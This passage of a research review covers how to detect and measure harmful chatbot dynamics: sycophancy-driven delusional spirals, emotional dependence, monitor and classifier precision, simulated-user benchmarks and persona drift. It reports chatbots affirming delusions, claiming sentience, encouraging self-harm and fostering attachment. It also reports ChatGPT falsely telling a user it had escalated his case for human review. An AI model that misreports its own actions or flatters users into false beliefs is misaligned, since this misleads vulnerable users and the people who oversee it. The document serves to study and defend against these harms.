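Precision in real traffic could be higher than 15%, because half of the ordinary messages in the test were deliberately hard. They showed one of the other 13 behaviors, and such messages made up only about a tenth of the donated conversations. If all the false alarms came from these messages, precision in real traffic would be close to 50%. An operator would have to label a random sample of its own traffic to find out where its precision falls between these figures.

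A detector with perfect precision in the test could still be wrong about most of the messages it flags in use. The best detector for claims that the chatbot was irreplaceable raised no false alarms, but with only 16 real examples, the researchers can have tested it on at most 320 other messages. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would have about an even chance of raising none on that many messages. In use, where these claims occurred in 16 of 12,726 messages, only about 37% of the messages it flagged would contain one.

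One remedy is to run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 4,700 messages would remain flagged, 87% of them real cases. But detectors tend to misclassify the same messages. When Nguyen and colleagues combined their three models by majority vote, the result was not consistently better than the best single model, which suggests that the models had many errors in common.

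### Why one message is not enough

Nguyen and colleagues want operators to respond to recurring and compounding patterns instead of single messages. In their data, no single behavior led to harm. Trusting the chatbot's advice seemed to matter more when the person also depended on the chatbot for comfort and doubted their own judgment.

The expected number of flags also supports this approach. With the detector from the example, a user who sends 1,000 messages and never shows the behavior will collect about 25 false flags, while a user who shows it in a tenth of 1,000 messages will collect about 112 flags. The totals are far apart, even though a single flag is weak evidence of which kind of user someone is. The operator has to compare flags with the number of messages sent, or it will just pick out the users who write the most. It also needs a long history for each user. The median donor's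 transcripts contained only 47 messages, counting both sides, and one or two flags among so few could easily be chance. False flags are also spread unevenly across users, since someone with an unusual way of writing may set off the same detector every day.

The proposed responses are graduated, and more intrusive ones should require stronger evidence. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask for the user's own view before giving advice. If the user begins to treat it as their only source of support, it could encourage them to consider other sources. Nguyen and colleagues would not let automated detection alone justify a drastic step such as cutting off access.

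Even mild measures can go badly. When one donor's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she could not afford one and was starting to hate herself.

The case for acting on patterns still rests mostly on plausibility. Half of the transcripts with usable timestamps covered less than three hours, so the study could seldom show reliance growing. It has only 12 conversations with harm, and its taxonomy lists "dependency" as a harm and "emotional dependence" as a behavior, so the two lists partly overlap. Testing whether a recurring pattern predicts later harm would require studies that follow users over months.

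A detector's performance also depends on how much of the conversation it reads. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots (2025)* proposes a "chaperone", a second model that checks every message from either side for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. It reads the entire preceding dialogue each time and scores each message several times. This should catch attachments that short excerpts don't reveal, but it takes much more computation as conversations grow. Checking each message of a 1,000-message conversation against everything before it means processing about 500,000 messages, although software can reuse some of the work. An operator could reserve this check for accounts already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

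### The Allan Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT, convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the safety classifiers from OpenAI's study with MIT on the million-word transcript, and they repeatedly flagged it.

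Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

These figures show that the warning signs were in the text and that a tool available at the time could detect them cheaply. Adler concluded that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the excessive validation but had not connected their signal to the rest of its safety system (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

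Running a classifier after a conversation does not show whether OpenAI ran it at the time or whether anyone saw the result. Both questions matter in lawsuits over flagged messages. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers on live chats.

It also leaves the false-alarm rate unknown. Adler chose the transcript because he already knew how the story ended. If the same classifier flagged 60% of ChatGPT's replies to contented users, 85% would be a weak signal. Phang and colleagues found that a typical classifier from this set rarely fired for most heavy users of voice mode, so Brooks's figures are probably unusual, but this does not show how they compare with other long text conversations. A proper test would run the classifiers on a random sample of conversations of similar length and count how many score as high as his. Only OpenAI has the data to do this. Even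 a good result would not show whether a warning in the first week would have changed Brooks's mind.

Brooks eventually realized, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, that ChatGPT had misled him. He then asked ChatGPT to report itself, a signal that needed no classifier to detect. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. Both claims were false. Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a chat.

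Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he protested, a second reply made general remarks about chatbots' errors, and a third exchange was no more helpful. Complaints like his are rare, and most people in a spiral will never send one, but nearly every one is worth reading. ChatGPT had invented an escalation procedure, which could have led a less persistent user to believe that the report had already been submitted.

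### Logs from 19 delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a larger set of such cases, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families did. Many of these people joined through a support group, and most of the chats for which the model is known were with GPT-4o. The team wrote 28 codes, such as "user expresses isolation" or "chatbot claims to be sentient", and used a version of Google's Gemini 3 to apply them to each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

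By this count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Absorbed users may be more inclined both to romance and to long conversations, so this correlation does not show that romance keeps people talking. Romantic interest would also work badly as a warning sign on Replika, which sells romantic partners as a feature.

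To check Gemini's labels, the researchers took ten messages it had flagged and ten random ones for each code, and three people rated each message. Recall was 96% over the whole sample but only 76% in the random half, because messages picked by the detector include few that it missed. Precision was also lower in the random half, where people confirmed 39% of the 49 flags, compared with 66% in the flagged half. This is probably because random messages contain more of the codes that Gemini applied too freely. An operator that audits only flagged messages will therefore overestimate its classifier's recall, perhaps badly.

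For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message Gemini flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. They could not count the messages Gemini missed, and they note that users may refer to suicide through many euphemisms. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

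All 19 people had been harmed, so the study has no ordinary conversations for comparison. Moore and colleagues therefore do not offer their codes as a way to tell delusional chats from others. They recommend the tool for broad statistics, or as a first filter before people read the messages. They also suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation.

Several of the same researchers then studied whether the user or the chatbot drives a spiral. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to chat logs from people with delusional thinking. In the model, each message can raise the level of delusion in later ones, and its influence builds up and then fades. A version with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Users tended to cause sharp, immediate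 increases, while chatbots kept the delusion going over longer periods. The largest effect over time was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

If that is right, an operator can learn a good deal by monitoring its chatbot's output, which is less intrusive than judging the user's state of mind. The finding also supports Adler's suggestion, reported by Nolan, that operators nudge people to end long sessions and start new ones. A new chat's prompt doesn't include the chatbot's earlier messages unless a memory feature adds them.

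### Fiction and belief

These methods are weakest on role-play. The stories that Nguyen and colleagues excluded made up about a quarter of the donated transcripts. Excluding them was sensible for a study of real reliance, since a storyteller's words need not express their own feelings, but the researchers picked them out by hand. An operator would need another classifier to do this, which would make its own errors, and on Character.AI it would have to exclude much of the conversation. The published detectors have not been tested on role-play, in which a character may declare every evening that it cannot live without the other.

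Some make-believe remained in the sample after the pure stories were removed. One of the 12 conversations with harm concerned a fictional breakup, and one example of treating the chatbot as a genuine companion is a user who asked about its "life as a spy".

Moore and colleagues revised their instructions to Gemini many times to get it to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. They also found people who moved from one to the other, including a participant who began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. A filter that exempted all fiction would have missed the start of this spiral, but treating role-play as sincere would flag a large share of Character.AI's customers. It may be more promising to look for the change itself, for instance when a user stops writing in the third person or starts asking whether the character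 is real, but neither study tested a detector for that.

### How far people agree

Precision and recall are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people often disagree. OpenAI reports that clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

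A rough calculation shows how this limits a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose each reply has a correct label and each clinician chooses it with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For agreement of 71% to 77%, q is between 82% and 87%. A flawless detector scored against a single clinician would therefore appear wrong about one time in six. Using the majority label from three clinicians would raise label accuracy to between 92% and 95%, which is one reason researchers use several raters.

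This works only if there is a correct label. Clinicians may disagree because one missed something, but they may also disagree about how much warmth a lonely person should get from a chatbot. In that case, adding raters would show more precisely how divided they are but wouldn't settle the question, and the operator would have to choose a standard. Georgetown Law criticizes OpenAI for not making clear what standards guide its definitions or describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

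Agreement also depends on the question. Researchers often report it on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On such a scale, the people who rated messages for Moore and colleagues reached 0.61 with each other, and Gemini reached 0.57 with their majority view, so the model did almost as well as a person. But for chatbot messages expressing friendship toward the user, all three raters agreed on only 10 of 20 messages, and Gemini's agreement with the majority was close to chance. The coders for Nguyen and colleagues had higher agreement, with a median of 0.73 across the overreliance behaviors and a low of 0.53 for compulsive return. But they had practiced together on the same codebook, which makes people more consistent without necessarily making them right.

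More labelled conversations would help with everything except the differences of opinion, but they are hard to get. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that wants to find the right moment to intervene as a user becomes attached to a chatbot. Because chats are private, the team has little of the large-scale data available to social media researchers. It is instead using court documents and simulated conversations in which an AI system plays the user.

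## Formal models and simulated users: how harm builds up over a conversation

Researchers can't rerun a real person's conversation with a less agreeable chatbot to see whether it would have ended differently. With an artificial user, they can repeat a conversation as often as they like and change one thing at a time. The artificial user can be a set of equations or a language model that plays a person.

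Most of this work concerns a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion or a need, the chatbot affirms it, and the user's next message expresses it slightly more strongly. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for emotional attachment. Each small step that the chatbot accepts becomes the baseline for the next, until the chatbot goes along with a relationship it would have declined at the start.

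### A mathematical model of a spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop formally. The user in the model is an ideal reasoner who weighs all evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If even this user can end up sure of something false, delusional spirals don't require careless thinking.

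The model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Vaccines are safe, but the user starts out only 50% sure of this. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and otherwise points away from it. The chatbot reports one of them to the user, who then updates her belief.

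The parameter π is the share of the chatbot's replies that are sycophantic. In these, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Its other replies are impartial, meaning that it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. It has no goal of convincing her of anything. The user assumes that all its replies are impartial.

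Her update rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(fact if vaccines are dangerous) / P(fact if vaccines are safe)

With these numbers, a fact that suggests danger multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a fact that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she needs 12 more replies suggesting danger than replies suggesting safety to become over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

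An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, whatever the user thinks, so in the long run she learns the truth. With a chatbot that flatters in every reply, the chance of a misleading fact depends on what she already believes:

| Her confidence in the false belief | Impartial chatbot | Flatterer limited to true facts | Flatterer that may invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
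| 71% | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% | 99% |

At the start, the truthful flatterer is no more misleading on average than the impartial chatbot. But if the user happens to get three more misleading replies than accurate ones early on, she passes 71%, and from there most replies push her further in the wrong direction.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level, so false information was only part of the problem. The rest came from fitting it to what the user had just said.

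### Truthful replies and warned users

An operator might try to break the loop by restricting the chatbot to true statements. In the model, this reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. For example, if the user says she is worried about the flu shot, the chatbot can accurately report one severe allergic reaction, which will strengthen her worry.

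The operator could also warn users. In the model, a warned user knows exactly how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies but must infer from the conversation how often it flatters. Spirals became much rarer with the warning, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to discount it, which makes a chatbot that flatters only some of the time the most dangerous for a warned user.

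When the two remedies were combined, warned users were still safer than unwarned ones, but a truthful sycophantic chatbot misled warned users more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective facts leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications. They conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy itself, since neither fact-checking nor warnings fully solves the problem.

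The researchers chose the model's numbers for plausibility and did not fit them to real conversations, so the size of these effects should not be taken literally. They also describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems right for reasoning about the chatbot's replies, but the model leaves out friends, newspapers and boredom. Real people may reason worse and still escape more easily, as Allan Brooks did after consulting a second chatbot. On the other hand, the simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, while a real one also builds on its own earlier messages.

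*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this work with a model in which the user's opinion has two stable states, one of them delusional. Outside evidence can move her from the delusional state to the accurate one if it is strong and authentic enough. Based on the numbers above, a single piece of evidence would have to be about 41 times more likely if her belief were false than if it were true to bring a user of the truthful flatterer down from 99% to the tipping point at 71%. Ordinary facts are only 1.5 times more likely, so she would need ten more accurate ones than misleading ones, and at this stage the chatbot mostly supplies misleading ones. If real spirals work this way, a mild reminder that chatbots make mistakes will do little for someone already convinced, and an operator has much more to gain by acting early.

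### From single messages to long conversations

To test actual chatbots, researchers have one language model play the user while another, the judge, grades each reply. The simplest tests use single messages instead of a conversation. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) collected 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI and identified the behaviors they described. Language models then wrote 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviors, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. A judge model rated each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery or human-like claims, and for traits that set boundaries, such as directing the user to other people.

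All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma-3 most of all. This partly reflects the scoring, which treats follow-up questions as a way to retain the user. How often the models set boundaries also depended on the topic. Claude-4-Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but when they disclosed loneliness or grief, it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries. An operator that tested only romantic messages would miss this weakness. INTIMA cannot detect the feedback loop because each test ends after one reply.

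Spiral-Bench, created by the researcher Sam Paech, runs whole conversations. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it consists of 30 simulated 20-turn chats in which the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". GPT-5 grades every reply for behaviors such as pushback, flattery and reinforcing a delusion. In the first results, from August 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

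Researchers normally run such tests through the programming interface (API) that developers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ChatGPT app behaves the same way. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into the app by hand for 14 of the Spiral-Bench scenarios, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller. Hidden instructions, filters and routing in the app could explain these differences, so an operator needs to test its finished product as well as the model inside it.

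In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behavior as GPT-4o, though it still flattered the user nearly once per turn. It also improved on when it referred users to outside help, which an average over the conversation would hide. The two models made referrals about equally often, but GPT-4o made them mostly near the start and GPT-5 increasingly toward the end, when the simulated user's beliefs had become more extreme.

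Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with Spiral-Bench's from August. In August, GPT-5 accessed through the programming interface showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, the model with the same name showed about the reverse ratio, which suggests that a benchmark score can go out of date without any announced change to the model.

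### Pressure toward attachment

CoMPASS, published in November 2026, applies the same method to companionship. Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four users, among them a student who wants help with homework and a recently widowed retiree making small talk. Each conversation begins with an ordinary request and lasts up to 12 turns. Depending on the condition, the user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, grows attached to it, hands decisions to it, or does all three. In a control condition, the user does none of these.

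Singh and colleagues ran 800 conversations with eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. The judge scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the behavior). These are the averages over all five conditions:

| Model | Treated as a person | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
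| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Most of these averages are below neutral, but they include the control conversations and the early turns. When the user applied all three pressures, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash told the widower that he had become "a permanent part" of its understanding of what it means to be a man of integrity. Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than scale.

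The judge in these results was also Claude Sonnet 4, which might favor models from its own family. A second judge, GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order, so favoritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But GPT-5.2 rarely gave a zero, which shrank the gap between the best and worst models from a factor of seven to 2.4. The judges also disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a given pressure raised a given model's score. No human rated the replies. An operator could use CoMPASS to choose between models, but not to measure how much safer one is than another.

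### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users follow instructions that real people do not have. The simulated user in CoMPASS is told to have a deep need to escalate, to carry on if the chatbot suggests professional help or talking to friends, and never to have a moment of insight. This makes for a good stress test, but it means that a gentle remark in the third turn can never be enough. A real person might take the advice, or might switch to a more agreeable app.

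In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting with GPT-5 while reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital. GPT-5 answered as though this were normal. This shows a weakness in the chatbot, but it also shows how unlike a real person in crisis the simulated user had become.

Results also depend on which character the simulated user plays. Hua (2025), in *AI Induced Psychosis*, found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of delusional personas. More detailed characters may help. *SimAI* (2026) used psychological models to simulate 42 vulnerable users, but leaves open whether its safety findings would hold with real users or with experts playing them. Research on chatbots that carry out tasks gives some reason to doubt that they would. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial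 User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that simulated users often lose track of their goals in long conversations, and that chatbots performed significantly worse when the simulated users were trained to write more realistically.

An alternative is to replay real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, most of them from the delusional spirals discussed in the previous section. The researchers gave a newer model the conversation up to each user message and graded its reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of replies, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Behaviors such as expressing romantic interest appeared in 11.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 27.0% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 53.4% from a version of Grok 4.20. Claude's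 lead in CoMPASS evidently does not extend to every model and test.

Longer histories made several behaviors worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that each additional 100 messages raised delusional behavior by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. This is the best evidence that short simulated conversations understate the risk. Singh and colleagues also saw a hint that behavior worsens with length in a 36-turn trial, where a Grok model was calling the user "my beloved" by the end.

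Unlike in a simulation, the user's words in a replay are real, but they cannot change in response to the new model. A reply that might have ended the spiral is still followed by the next message in the old transcript. The new model also has to continue from another chatbot's replies, when its own might never have led to that point. And because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, almost any rerun will look like an improvement. When they reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, it showed delusional behavior in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals, so the rerun is the fairer baseline for judging newer models.

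### The chaperone experiment

Simulated conversations can also test a safeguard. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) used them to test the "chaperone" described in the previous section, which checks for a parasocial relationship (a one-sided emotional bond). Claude generated 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. A parasocial bond developed in ten, the chatbot was sycophantic but no bond formed in another ten, and the last ten had neither problem.

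The chaperone, also a Claude model, judged each message five times. Under the main rule, it blocked a conversation only if all five votes agreed. It caught all ten parasocial dialogues, after an average of 2.2 messages, and blocked none of the other 20. Looser rules caught the same ten but added false alarms:

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial | Sycophantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
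| Three of five | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One of five | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Rath and colleagues prefer to require a unanimous vote because the chaperone can catch a missed case at the next message, while a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation. But as with the ChatGPT classifiers, more checks also mean more false alarms. Under the one-vote rule, the chaperone flagged fewer than half of the messages in the sycophantic dialogues, yet it blocked nine of the ten conversations.

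The perfect score is weak evidence. The chaperone raised no false alarms in 20 conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. It also had no misses in ten, but could still be missing a quarter of real cases. The dialogues were also easy to judge. In one, a user mentions a text from an ex, and the chatbot's first reply includes "I worship and adore everything about you!" Few commercial chatbots would open like that, and detecting a bond that is obvious by the second message doesn't show that the chaperone can detect one that forms over weeks. The same family of models wrote and judged the dialogues, which probably made the task even easier.

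The method used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot. Under the unanimous rule, an operator could reduce this by stopping at the first negative vote. The operator would also have to decide what to do after blocking a reply. Rath and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite it. In one of their examples, the original chatbot told a user alone on a Friday night that it was thrilled to have them all to itself, while the rewritten reply said that nights at home can be peaceful. They did not test how people would react to such a change of tone mid-conversation.

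### Simulated social worlds

All these tests cover only the conversation with the chatbot, while much of the harm at issue happens outside it. One proposal would also simulate the user's daily life. It builds on Smallville, a 2023 experiment in which language models controlled 25 characters in a virtual town. The characters remembered events, talked to each other and organized a Valentine's Day party. In the proposed test, a companion chatbot would advise one such character for several simulated weeks. Researchers could then track whether the character's opinions and habits changed, and could repeat the experiment with a character who had, for instance, radical political views or a mental illness.

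The character might also stop seeing friends, a change that an operator's logs would not show in a real user. But whether it does depends on what a language model has learned about how lonely people behave, and nobody has established that this matches what they do. According to the proposal, such characters may be very poor models of human users. It recommends the method mainly for studying how a companion behaves over a long relationship, where an unexpected result would at least give the operator something to look for among real users.

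## Experiments on models: setting a persona and keeping it stable

An operator can set a persona by describing it in the prompt, by training the model to behave that way, or by adjusting the numbers inside the model while it generates text. Researchers have tested all three methods in controlled experiments that measure what happens to the persona. Hardly any of the experiments involve human users, so they show little about how the persona affects the people talking to it.

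### Why a character description fades

If the prompt begins by describing a sarcastic vampire, sarcastic replies become more likely. Each reply is then added to the prompt, so early replies in character make later replies more likely to stay in character too. The same model would play a nurse just as easily if the prompt described one.

A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token (a word or part of a word), attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 500-token persona description would receive half the total in a 1,000-token prompt and 1% in a 50,000-token one.

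*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured these weights in a small model, LLaMA2-7B, and found a less even decline. The share going to the system prompt (the instructions at the start) stayed roughly constant within each of the chatbot's replies but dropped sharply between replies. The user's messages therefore seem to weaken the instructions more than the chatbot's own words do.

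To see whether behavior changed as well, Li and colleagues gave two copies of a larger model different instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk for eight rounds. The model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. A companion might likewise take on the mood or manner of the person it talks to. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the system prompt, the model followed its instructions better. This supports their explanation that the loss of attention causes the change in behavior, rather than both having a common cause.

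Newer models can hold much longer conversations in memory, but their personas still fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The characters included the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

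The characters lost some of their style, knowledge and consistency in both kinds of dialogue, and lost more when the user asked for help with tasks. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's had fallen by 41%. The whole dialogue fit in the models' context windows, so the character's description was still in the prompt. The loss was smaller in larger models but still significant in the largest.

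Companion chats resemble the interviews more than the task dialogues, so their characters should stay more stable, at least until the user asks for help with a task such as homework. The test dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection, but short compared with devoted users' chats. The Doubao user described earlier, for example, exchanged about 35,000 messages with her character.

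One benefit was that models refused more harmful questions as their characters faded. At the start, models playing a character answered more of these questions than the plain model did. One model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully when it was asked first, but refused it after 102 rounds. An operator that keeps such a character vivid may also keep the model answering harmful questions.

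### Reminding the model of its character

The simplest way to keep a persona stable is to repeat its description. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, so a falling score meant that the models playing the student were drifting from the persona.

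The researchers repeated the full description in some conversations and sent a two-sentence reminder to stay in character in others. They did this either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far. In a third version, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short correction about whatever had changed. Each of these messages affected only the next reply.

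| Intervention | Average score at start | Average score at end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

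Waiting for drift before making corrections worked no better overall than making them on a fixed schedule. Monitoring helped when it was used to decide the content of the correction. The 87% figure slightly overstates the benefit, because it covers only the period after the interventions could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the median score fell by 6.9 points with targeted corrections, compared with 21.0 without intervention, so about a third of the drift remained.

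An affectionate companion would probably drift more slowly than this student. Leins and colleagues left out personas with few or no ADHD symptoms because earlier work had found that they barely drifted, which suggests that characters close to a model's normal manner are the easiest to keep stable. A surly or absent-minded character would need more help to stay in character. The targeted version also requires several extra model calls every few messages, which would be expensive for a service with millions of free users.

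Short reminders rely on the original description still being in the prompt, but a software fault can remove it. In February 2026, an always-on assistant named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to software that sent Paul's description at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was intact.

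In a reconstruction, the agent went through one or more automated check-ins before a person wrote to it. It failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the description, for instance by treating Paul as a third party or ignoring the message. With the description in every prompt, it failed in none of 20. It also kept its identity in all 20 sessions that replaced the check-ins with a human conversation containing many references to Paul. The conversation history could thus maintain the character for a while, but a single automated exchange was usually enough to break it.

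Fraile Navarro restored the description in ten sessions, and Paul came back in all of them. When the user objected instead, the agent resumed normal conversation in about a third of the affected sessions. But when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 such agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had the description throughout. The experiment covers one model and essentially one character, but it gives operators a good reason to log the prompt used for each reply, since a chat can read normally after the persona is gone.

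### Training a model to be warm

Training a trait into a model removes the need to specify it in the prompt, but can also cause unintended changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with warmth, the trait that companion services most obviously want, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026).

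The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions included a remark about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both.

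| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are averages over all five models, and the gap was wider in some cases. In the paper's example, a user who has been feeling down says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Sadness and mistaken beliefs often occur together in companion chats, so an operator that tests only on neutral questions will underestimate the problem.

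Standard tests would not have revealed it either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one of them, and they refused harmful requests about equally often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference. Asking for warmth in the prompt, without training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

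Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause.

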